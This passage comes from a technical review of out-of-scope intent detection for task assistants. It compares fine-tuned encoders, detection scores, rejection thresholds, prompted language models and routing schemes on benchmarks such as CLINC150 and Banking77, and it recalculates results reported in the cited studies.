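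Sometimes a classifier had the same accuracy in both tests, presumably because the tuning had selected the same threshold, so accuracy can't explain the difference in its rejection rates. With five examples per banking intent, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 83.8% in both tests, but it rejected 97.0% of the general OOD queries and only 78.4% of the same-domain ones. BERT on credit cards had an accuracy of 74.1% in both, and it rejected 95.5% of the general queries and 76.5% of the same-domain ones.

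Comparing the encoders with each other takes more care, because a strict threshold lowers accuracy as Zhang and colleagues measure it and raises the share of OOD requests caught. Fortunately, they also report precision, from which one can work out how many supported requests each system rejected. For example, RoBERTa with ten examples per Banking77 intent rejected 79.1% of 1,080 same-domain OOD requests, or 854. These made up 55.8% of everything it rejected, so it must also have rejected about 677 of the 2,000 supported requests, or 34%. The same calculation gives the fourth column here, in percent:

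| Encoder | Accuracy | OOD requests rejected | Supported requests rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 27.3 | 87.6 | 64 | 23 |
| ELECTRA | 40.1 | 84.0 | 53 | 31 |
| BERT | 52.5 | 77.3 | 40 | 37 |
| ToD-BERT | 54.3 | 76.9 | 38 | 39 |
| RoBERTa | 59.7 | 79.1 | 34 | 45 |

ALBERT rejected the most OOD requests, but it also rejected almost two thirds of the supported requests. The last column subtracts false alarms from correct rejections, and ranking the encoders by it gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The two rankings also match with five examples per intent.

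So accuracy and detection are still related among pretrained encoders, at least when training data are scarce and accuracies are far apart. Part of this relation comes from how the measures are calculated, because wrongly rejecting a supported request lowers both accuracy and the difference. Pretraining may also still be the common cause, since these encoders were not all pretrained in the same way. RoBERTa, the best of the five, learned from much more text than BERT did. Pretraining on dialogues with assistants gave ToD-BERT only a small advantage over BERT here.

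Comparing results from the same encoder with different numbers of training examples rules out differences between encoders as the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues went from five to ten examples per Banking77 intent, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 59.7%, and the difference between its correct and false rejection rates rose from 31 to 45 points. BERT's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 52.5%, and its difference rose from 21 to 37 points. The additional examples could have improved accuracy and detection separately, so labelled data may also be a common cause. In either case, developers will benefit from collecting more examples if they can.

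Training on more data doesn't prevent every detection failure. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the available banking and credit-card examples and then masked the words that a held-out intent shared with a known one. Masking reduced a request to improve a credit score to little more than "i'd ... to make my ... better", but the model still assigned a probability of 0.86 to the intent of changing a credit limit.

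### Larger models and different training methods

Cho, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, compared six related language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They list AUROC for each size but not accuracy. With LoRA training on CLINC150, the results in percent include:

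| Model | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 93.2 | 95.8 | 77.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 95.4 | 97.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 96.2 | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| GPT-J | 97.3 | 98.5 | 97.9 |

Between the medium and large versions of GPT-2, Mahalanobis AUROC rose by 14.5 points and MSP AUROC by only 0.8. Both scores come from the same classifiers, so no single change in accuracy can account for both increases. Cho and colleagues suspect that distance scores do badly in these models because the features come from the last token, which the model uses mainly to predict the next word. That doesn't explain why the problem almost disappears in the larger versions.

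They also conclude that model size helps much less with same-domain requests than with general ones. Their results for full fine-tuning don't clearly support this. From the smallest model to the largest, AUROC with the energy score rose from 96.8% to 98.4% on CLINC150 and from 90.1% to 93.7% on a split of Banking77 into known and unknown intents. The gain in percentage points was larger on Banking77, though detection there remained clearly worse.

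The best evidence against a pure common-cause explanation is in their appendix, which lists six earlier methods that all use BERT-base on CLINC150:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2021 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| Shu and colleagues, 2017 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| Shen and colleagues, 2021 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
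| Cho and colleagues, 2022 | 97.0 | 98.3 |

Accuracy and AUROC have a correlation of 0.95 across the six methods, and pretraining can't be the reason because all six start from the same encoder. From the lowest row to the highest, AUROC rises by 2.5 points and accuracy by 2.8, so fewer classification mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gain in AUROC. But the methods also use different detection scores and were designed to improve detection, and a good method may well improve both detection and accuracy.

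### One encoder on six tasks

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, kept the encoder and training method the same. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on several datasets, five times each, and applied eight detection scores to every classifier. The table shows their AUROC in percent, averaged over two OOD sources per classifier. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) is a score that combines features and logits.

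| Training data | Kind of shift | Accuracy | MSP | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, computers | semantic | 89.2 | 90.7 | 96.4 | 98.2 |
| Newsgroups, politics | semantic | 94.7 | 92.9 | 96.1 | 97.8 |
| Newsgroups, sports | semantic | 97.5 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| SST-2 | background | 93.9 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 82.0 |
| IMDB | background | 94.7 | 80.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Yelp | background | 96.9 | 85.6 | 91.6 | 93.8 |

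The politics and IMDB classifiers use the same encoder and have the same accuracy, 94.7%, but their MSP results are 12 points apart. With the nearest-neighbour score, the IMDB classifier does slightly better. We can therefore learn very little about which classifier is better at detecting out-of-distribution text by comparing accuracy across different tasks.

Within each kind of shift, detection with MSP improves as accuracy rises, while the two feature-based scores show no consistent trend. This agrees with the results during fine-tuning, where MSP improved with accuracy and Mahalanobis distance did not. But each group has only three datasets, and an easier task could improve both accuracy and detection with MSP.

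Baran and colleagues also tested their detectors on nonsense text. They trained a classifier on seven classes of news headlines, then made fake headlines by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a class. The nearest-neighbour score detected these with an AUROC of 67.6%, and MSP with 59.0%. RoBERTa must learn something about word order in pretraining, but the detectors seem to use little of it.

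### Large language models without a classifier

If pretraining helps detection directly, it should do so even when there is no intent classifier. The likelihood ratio of Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, which compares a language model before and after fine-tuning on unlabelled IND texts, provides such a test. Taking logarithms, and reversing their sign so that familiar inputs score higher, gives

$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

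Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a long supported request from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-36}$ and lowers that of a short unsupported one from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-13}$. The scores are 9.2 and −2.3, so the supported request correctly ranks as more familiar. Using only the probability from the fine-tuned model would rank the unsupported request as far more familiar.

The justification comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the true probability of every text under the IND and OOD distributions were known, thresholding the ratio of the two would catch the most OOD texts possible at any given false-alarm rate. The OOD distribution is unknown, so Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use the original model in its place, assuming that OOD inputs will be ordinary human language.

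The assumption sometimes fails. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned only on legitimate text messages, the ratio detected spam with an AUROC of 86.6%, while the plain probability from the original model reached 96.0%. Spammers misspell words on purpose, so their messages are not ordinary language. On company emails, where deliberate misspelling is presumably less common, the ratio reached 99.1% and the plain probability 72.1%.

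On Snips, the ratio had an AUROC of 99.3%, while Mahalanobis distance with an encoder fine-tuned on intent labels had 97.8%. On CLINC150, where labels helped much more, increasing Llama 2 from 7 to 13 billion parameters didn't narrow the gap between the two methods.

Pretrained models can also supply OOD examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to generate them for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. False-positive rates fell sharply, in some cases to zero, while accuracy on the original task stayed high.

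The simplest approach uses a pretrained model without labels or fine-tuning. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, averaged the token vectors of each text and computed the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the overall mean of the IND texts. On CLINC150, AUROC was 79.1% with BERT, and 85.6%, 86.7% and 90.3% with Qwen3 language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Because this method has no intent classifier, intent accuracy could not have caused the improvement.

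Newer and larger models were not always better. When Barkley and colleagues used SST film reviews as IND data and other text collections as OOD inputs, BERT reached 96.5% and the largest Qwen3 model 95.1%. Averaging the token vectors may waste information. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) instead learn how to combine the vectors, which reduced FPR95 from 27.8% to 4.7% for a model that summarises news.

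Barkley and colleagues write that pretrained models without fine-tuning can rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. For CLINC150, this claim depends on a weak comparison, because the fine-tuned BERT models in their table were trained on the requests but not on the intent labels. The best of them reached 82.1%. When Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the intent labels, Mahalanobis distance reached 97.3%, seven points above a Qwen3 model more than thirty times its size.

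## From ranking to rejecting: thresholds, out-of-scope labels and prompted language models

A detection score only ranks requests, but an assistant also has to accept or reject each one. Neither accuracy nor AUROC determines the threshold developers choose for this. That threshold is the system's operating point, and it fixes two rates. OOD recall, $R$, is the share of OOD inputs the system rejects. The false-rejection rate, $f$, is the share of IND inputs it rejects.

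Raising the threshold on a score never lowers either rate. From here on, a rejected IND input counts as an error, so raising the threshold also never increases IND accuracy, which is at most $1-f$. A system that rejects everything has 100% OOD recall and zero IND accuracy.

### Three ways to reject a request

The most flexible way is to put a threshold on a detection score, because developers can move the threshold without retraining anything.

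Another way is to train the classifier with an extra "out-of-scope" class. The operating point then depends partly on how common OOD examples are in the training data. Suppose the classifier gives the extra class a probability of $p$, and OOD inputs make up a share $\pi_{\text{train}}$ of the training data but $\pi_{\text{use}}$ of the requests in use. If nothing else differs, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability $p'$:

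$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

CLINC150 has 100 OOD and 15,000 IND queries for training, but 1,000 and 4,500 for testing, so the last factor is about 33. A query with a 10% probability of being out of scope at the training set's proportions has a 79% probability at the test set's. A classifier that isn't adjusted for this difference will reject too few queries.

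The newest way to reject inputs is to list the intents in a language model's prompt and let the model answer "out of scope". This method has no threshold to adjust, so the prompt's wording and examples help set the operating point.

### The first results on CLINC150

When Larson and colleagues published the dataset, they tested seven classifiers with a threshold and with an extra class. They chose each threshold for the best validation score, treating "out of scope" as one more intent. DialogFlow and Rasa are platforms for building assistants, and the MLP is a small network that takes ready-made sentence vectors as input. The numbers are in percent:

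| Classifier | Extra class: accuracy | OOD recall | Threshold: accuracy | OOD recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 89.0 | 9.7 | 88.6 | 28.3 |
| SVM on word counts | 91.0 | 14.5 | 88.2 | 18.0 |
| CNN | 91.2 | 18.9 | 90.9 | 30.9 |
| Rasa | 91.5 | 45.3 | 90.9 | 31.2 |
| DialogFlow | 91.7 | 14.0 | 90.8 | 26.7 |
| MLP | 93.5 | 47.4 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| BERT | 96.9 | 40.3 | 96.2 | 52.3 |

The correlation between accuracy and OOD recall, calculated from these numbers, is 0.94 with a threshold and 0.66 with an extra class. This supports Zheng and Chen somewhat, but less than a correlation with AUROC would, because the seven classifiers may have different false-rejection rates. Larson and colleagues don't report precision, reasoning that a wrongly accepted request gets a completely wrong response, while a wrongly rejected one only makes the user try again.

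Replacing the extra class with a threshold raised BERT's recall by 12 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points. Larson and colleagues also tried a separate first classifier that only decides whether a query is supported. With BERT, this approach had a recall of 40% to 47%, depending on how they balanced the first classifier's training data.

Halving the IND training data lowered the accuracy of all seven extra-class classifiers but raised their OOD recall, from 9.7% to 23.2% for FastText and from 45.3% to 55.0% for Rasa. The formula predicts this rise because less IND data makes the OOD class relatively more common. The higher recall therefore doesn't show that the weaker classifiers had better features.

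Adding 150 OOD training queries had a similar effect without the same loss of accuracy. BERT's recall rose to 59.2%, and its accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Rasa had the highest recall, 66.0%, but its accuracy was almost six points below BERT's.

### Thresholds that fail on new requests

A good AUROC means a good threshold may exist, but developers still have to find it. The usual way of choosing a threshold failed badly for distance scores in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques* (Khosla and Gangadharaiah, 2022).

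Khosla and Gangadharaiah fine-tuned RoBERTa on seven datasets and chose thresholds to maximise the sum of IND accuracy and OOD recall on validation data. In one set-up, they used the same IND validation examples to tune the classifier and choose the threshold. In the other, they reserved a third of those examples for choosing the threshold. The table gives test results in percent, averaged over ten runs. Accuracy here covers all test inputs, with OOD as one more class.

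| Dataset and score | AUROC | Accuracy, shared examples | Accuracy, separate examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, MSP | 96.5 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CLINC150, Mahalanobis | 97.6 | 83.7 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150, cosine | 97.4 | 52.3 | 91.8 |
| Banking77, MSP | 90.6 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| Banking77, Mahalanobis | 94.2 | 71.6 | 83.4 |
| Banking77, cosine | 93.5 | 52.5 | 83.1 |

(The AUROC column is for the shared set-up. It differed by less than a point in the other.)

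On Banking77, 51% of the test inputs are OOD, so a system that rejects everything would be right 51% of the time. The cosine detector with the bad threshold did barely better, and its F1 for known intents was 6.0%. Its AUROC gave no sign of this failure, as it was higher than MSP's.

Khosla and Gangadharaiah suspect that the classifier slightly overfitted the validation examples during tuning. A simpler explanation for the cosine score is that they define it as the highest similarity between a request and any example in the validation set, so each validation request matches itself perfectly. That would explain its validation AUROC of 100.0% on all seven datasets. A threshold just below perfect similarity looks ideal on the validation data, but new requests have no copies there to match. Mahalanobis distance would have a milder form of this problem if they estimated the class means and covariance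 from the validation set, but they don't specify which data they used. MSP doesn't compare requests with stored examples, and its threshold carried over well to new requests.

Results at a fixed threshold can also be misleading. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) held out half the intents in six datasets as OOD inputs. Their baseline classifier, a small network on top of a frozen encoder, rejected every request with an MSP below 0.9. On CLINC150 and Banking77, F1 for known intents was 95.9% and 92.7%, but OOD recall was 56.0% and 42.5%. On three company datasets with 5 to 10 training examples per intent, F1 was between 66% and 75%, and OOD recall was between 82% and 86%.

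Across all six datasets, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and OOD recall is −0.82, probably because a poorly trained classifier is unsure about nearly everything, so a strict threshold rejects more in-distribution and OOD inputs alike. Its high OOD recall is therefore weak evidence that it can tell them apart.

### A language model against two trained classifiers

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas compared three systems on the full CLINC150 test set. Two were classifiers with an extra class trained on 250 OOD queries. One used logistic regression on weighted word counts (TF-IDF), and the other was a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The third, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, received only the list of intents and could answer "oos".

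They give recall and F1 for OOD queries in their table of results, but not precision. Since F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, one can recover precision and then the false-rejection rate:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}, \qquad f = R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)\frac{n_{\text{OOD}}}{n_{\text{IND}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{OOD}}$ is the number of out-of-distribution test queries (1,000) and $n_{\text{IND}}$ is the number of in-distribution ones (4,500). The last two columns of the table come from this calculation. All numbers in the table are percentages.

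| System | IND accuracy | OOD recall | OOD F1 | OOD precision | IND queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 90.7 | 36.4 | 51.7 | 89 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa | 96.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 | 98 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 84 | 3.5 |

RoBERTa, the more accurate of the two trained classifiers, was also clearly the better detector, since it caught more OOD queries and rejected fewer IND queries. But Claude had the lowest accuracy and by far the highest recall.

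Recall alone exaggerates Claude's advantage over RoBERTa. Claude caught 275 more OOD queries, but it also rejected about 158 supported queries, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. These rejections don't explain Claude's lower accuracy, because it would have reached only 92.7% even if it had answered all of those queries correctly.

RoBERTa's operating point was strongly biased against rejecting queries. OOD queries made up 1.6% of its training data and 18% of the test set, so by the formula for an extra class, the odds it gave to "out of scope" were too low by a factor of about 13. Khosla and Gangadharaiah's results suggest that a different decision rule could help substantially. Using RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance and a separately chosen threshold, they got an OOD F1 of 82.1% on the same test set, which closes about three quarters of the gap between 73.0% and Claude's 85.0%. Their overall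 accuracy, with OOD as a class, was also higher than Claude's, at 92.1% against 88.5%. The comparison is rough because the training runs differ, but much of the fine-tuned encoder's apparent weakness seems to come from its decision rule.

Which system is better also depends on how often users ask for something unsupported. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 requests are unsupported and the error rates stay the same. Claude would wrongly accept about 7 of these and wrongly reject 33 supported requests, while RoBERTa would accept about 21 and reject 2. Claude's precision would fall to 56%. Wrong intents aside, Claude would be the better choice only if accepting an unsupported request were more than about twice as bad as rejecting a supported one, as it probably is for a system that moves money.

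Sali and Toraman found a similar reversal with GPT-4o, although their OOD inputs were held-out intents. On CLINC150, GPT-4o without examples had a lower F1 for known intents than their baseline classifier (88.5% against 95.9%) but a higher OOD recall (82.9% against 56.0%).

### When language models accept too much

Earlier language models did much worse. *Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5) with detectors built on fine-tuned encoders. With half the CLINC150 intents held out, ChatGPT had an IND accuracy of 82.4% and an OOD recall of 37.3%. UniNL, which uses nearest neighbours both to train its encoder and to compute its detection score, had an IND accuracy of 95.8% and an OOD recall of 80.0%.

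ChatGPT was especially sensitive to the number of intents. With 5 banking intents in the prompt and no examples, its accuracy was 96.4% and its OOD recall 72.6%. With 40 intents, accuracy fell to 67.3% and OOD recall to 31.9%. The longer list probably gave it more plausible wrong answers to choose from.

Examples helped with accuracy but not always with detection. These are the results with 40 intents, in percent:

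| System | IND accuracy | OOD recall |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no examples | 67.3 | 31.9 |
| ChatGPT, 1 example per intent | 76.5 | 45.6 |
| ChatGPT, 3 examples per intent | 83.1 | 40.9 |
| ChatGPT, 5 examples per intent | 86.8 | 32.8 |
| UniNL | 86.9 | 77.3 |

Giving ChatGPT five examples instead of one raised its accuracy by 10 points and lowered its OOD recall by 13. With five examples, it was as accurate as UniNL but caught less than half as many OOD requests. By the same calculation from F1 as before, ChatGPT rejected about 3% of supported requests and gave another 10% the wrong intent, while UniNL rejected about 12% and gave only about 1% the wrong intent. Systems with the same IND accuracy can therefore differ greatly in both their OOD recall and the mistakes they make on supported requests. The difference in rejection rates on supported requests is far too small to account for all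 of UniNL's advantage in recall.

Wang, He and colleagues also compared six language models. The correlation between accuracy and OOD recall, calculated from their results, is 0.13. GPT-4 was 13 points more accurate than ChatGPT but had almost the same recall, 49.5% against 48.5%.

The finding about long lists is weaker for newer models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of OOD queries with all 150 intents in its prompt. Closely related intents are still difficult. In Sali and Toraman's tests on Banking77, GPT-4o caught 66.0% of OOD requests when given no examples. With up to 45 examples per intent, its F1 for known intents rose from 77.2% to 90.7%, but its OOD recall fell to 53.9%. ChatGPT had shown the same trade-off, but on CLINC150 examples improved both measures.

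Conversations between several people seem even harder. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) tested three open language models on dialogues with a hospital's receptionist robot. It compared them with a BERT classifier that was trained on ten examples per intent and rejected an utterance when five trained copies disagreed too much. BERT had a higher OOD F1 than the best language model, DeepSeek-R1 (40.7% against 35.9%), despite much lower accuracy.

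Their percentages fit a test set of 133 supported and 27 unsupported utterances, which makes it possible to work out the counts behind them:

| System | Supported, right intent | Supported, rejected | Unsupported, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67 of 133 | 63 of 133 | 23 of 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 119 of 133 | 5 of 133 | 7 of 27 |
| Llama-3 70B | 116 of 133 | 4 of 133 | 1 of 27 |

BERT caught most unsupported utterances by rejecting more than half of all utterances, while the language models rejected very few. The five-point difference in F1 barely reflects this, and with 27 unsupported utterances it could easily be due to chance.

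### Prompts and internal scores

Changing a prompt can shift the operating point, as changing a threshold does, but less predictably. Wang, He and colleagues tried five prompts with Llama 2. Their original prompt gave an accuracy of 56.8% and an OOD recall of 49.5%. When they asked the model to name the new intent of any unsupported request, accuracy rose to 63.3% and recall fell to 28.4%. Putting the request before the instructions lowered both accuracy and recall, so that change made the system worse however the two errors are weighted.

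Language models can also answer with an intent that is not on the list they were given. On the original CLINC150 test, ChatGPT invented an intent for about 8.5% of the queries. For example, it answered "math" when asked how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100. Wang, He and colleagues count these answers as failures, but a developer could reasonably treat them as rejections.

A single accept-or-reject answer also distorts AUROC. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024), language models get a score of 1 for accepting a request and 0 for rejecting it. Every pair of inputs with the same answer is then a tie, and AUROC reduces to

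$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + R - f}{2}$$

In Rodrigues and Vas's CLINC150 comparison, this gives 91% for Claude and 79% for RoBERTa. But RoBERTa with MSP reaches almost 97% when Khosla and Gangadharaiah use its full range of scores. Comparing the AUROC of a language model's yes-or-no answers with the AUROC of a classifier's graded scores is therefore unfair to the language model.

Comparisons between the language models' own results avoid this problem. Arora, Jain and Merugu built sets of shopping intents and merged some of the intents into broader ones, for instance requests for laptops under a certain price and requests for laptops with good reviews. Broader intents hardly changed the language models' IND accuracy, because they are easy to recognise, but made OOD detection clearly worse, because their limits are harder to infer.

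The same paper restores an adjustable threshold for models whose internal features are accessible. The language model first picks an intent without the option to reject. The system then compares the request's features with those of training examples for that intent, and rejects the request if the average similarity is too low. With Mistral-7B on requests to a fitness-supplement shop, OOD recall rose from 37.6% to 78.2%, while IND accuracy fell from 86.3% to 73.6%. On a gaming company's requests, recall rose from 20.5% to 95.0% and IND accuracy fell from 68.9% to 41.1%. Overall accuracy on the gaming requests still more than doubled, from 35.7% to 78.0%, because about 68% of the test requests were unsupported. The overall result would be much worse for a company whose customers mostly make supported requests.

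The probability a language model assigns to its own answer could also serve as a score. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) measured the accuracy of 41 models and, on one dataset, calibration, which is how well such probabilities match accuracy. Training models to follow instructions made calibration worse in five of eight comparisons and better in three. The study did not test rejection, so developers who choose a model from its accuracy ranking still need to measure the model's OOD recall.

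### Sending only the doubtful requests to a language model

Speed is a good reason to keep the small classifier. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median latency of 2.4 milliseconds per request for RoBERTa and 981 for Claude. A routing system uses the classifier for most requests and passes the uncertain ones to a language model.

Arora, Jain and Merugu run a small classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off. If the predictions differ, a language model classifies the text instead. On data from the same source as the training examples, this method's F1 was within about two points of the language model's, with roughly half the delay.

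In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) use the clustering error of Gulati and colleagues to decide which requests are uncertain. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, receives these uncertain requests with only the classifier's three most likely intents, and can choose one or reject them all. To train it to reject without using real OOD data, they fine-tune it on supported requests with the correct intent removed from the list.

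This training matters more than how many requests the model receives. On requests to a deployed assistant, sending everything to the fine-tuned model gave an OOD recall of 69.8%, compared with 40.3% for the original model. Precision was about 51% for both, and IND accuracy rose from 76.8% to 85.6%, so the fine-tuned system is better at detection and doesn't just reject more requests. Without fine-tuning, overall F1 fell from 83.1% to 74.8% as more requests went to the language model. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) reports that Llama 3's detection was still limited after fine-tuning on known classes only, and attributes this to the lack of OOD examples.

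Sali and Toraman give the language model an even narrower task. Their baseline classifier proposes one intent, and GPT-4o confirms or rejects it after seeing examples. On Banking77, a neutral prompt gave 93.0% F1 on known intents and 62.7% OOD recall. A more sceptical prompt raised recall to 84.0% and lowered F1 to 89.7%. They also had GPT-4o choose among all the intents itself. When it saw examples, it caught fewer OOD requests than under either of the other prompts. Without examples, it caught slightly more than under the neutral prompt.

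IND accuracy matters in these combined systems because the language model depends on the classifier's suggestions. If the correct intent is not among the three that Zaera and colleagues pass on, the language model can't choose it. They think a weak first classifier explains their low IND accuracy of 55.7% on the gaming requests. Routing also depends on the classifier's uncertainty score, so an unsupported request to which it gives a low score never reaches the language model.
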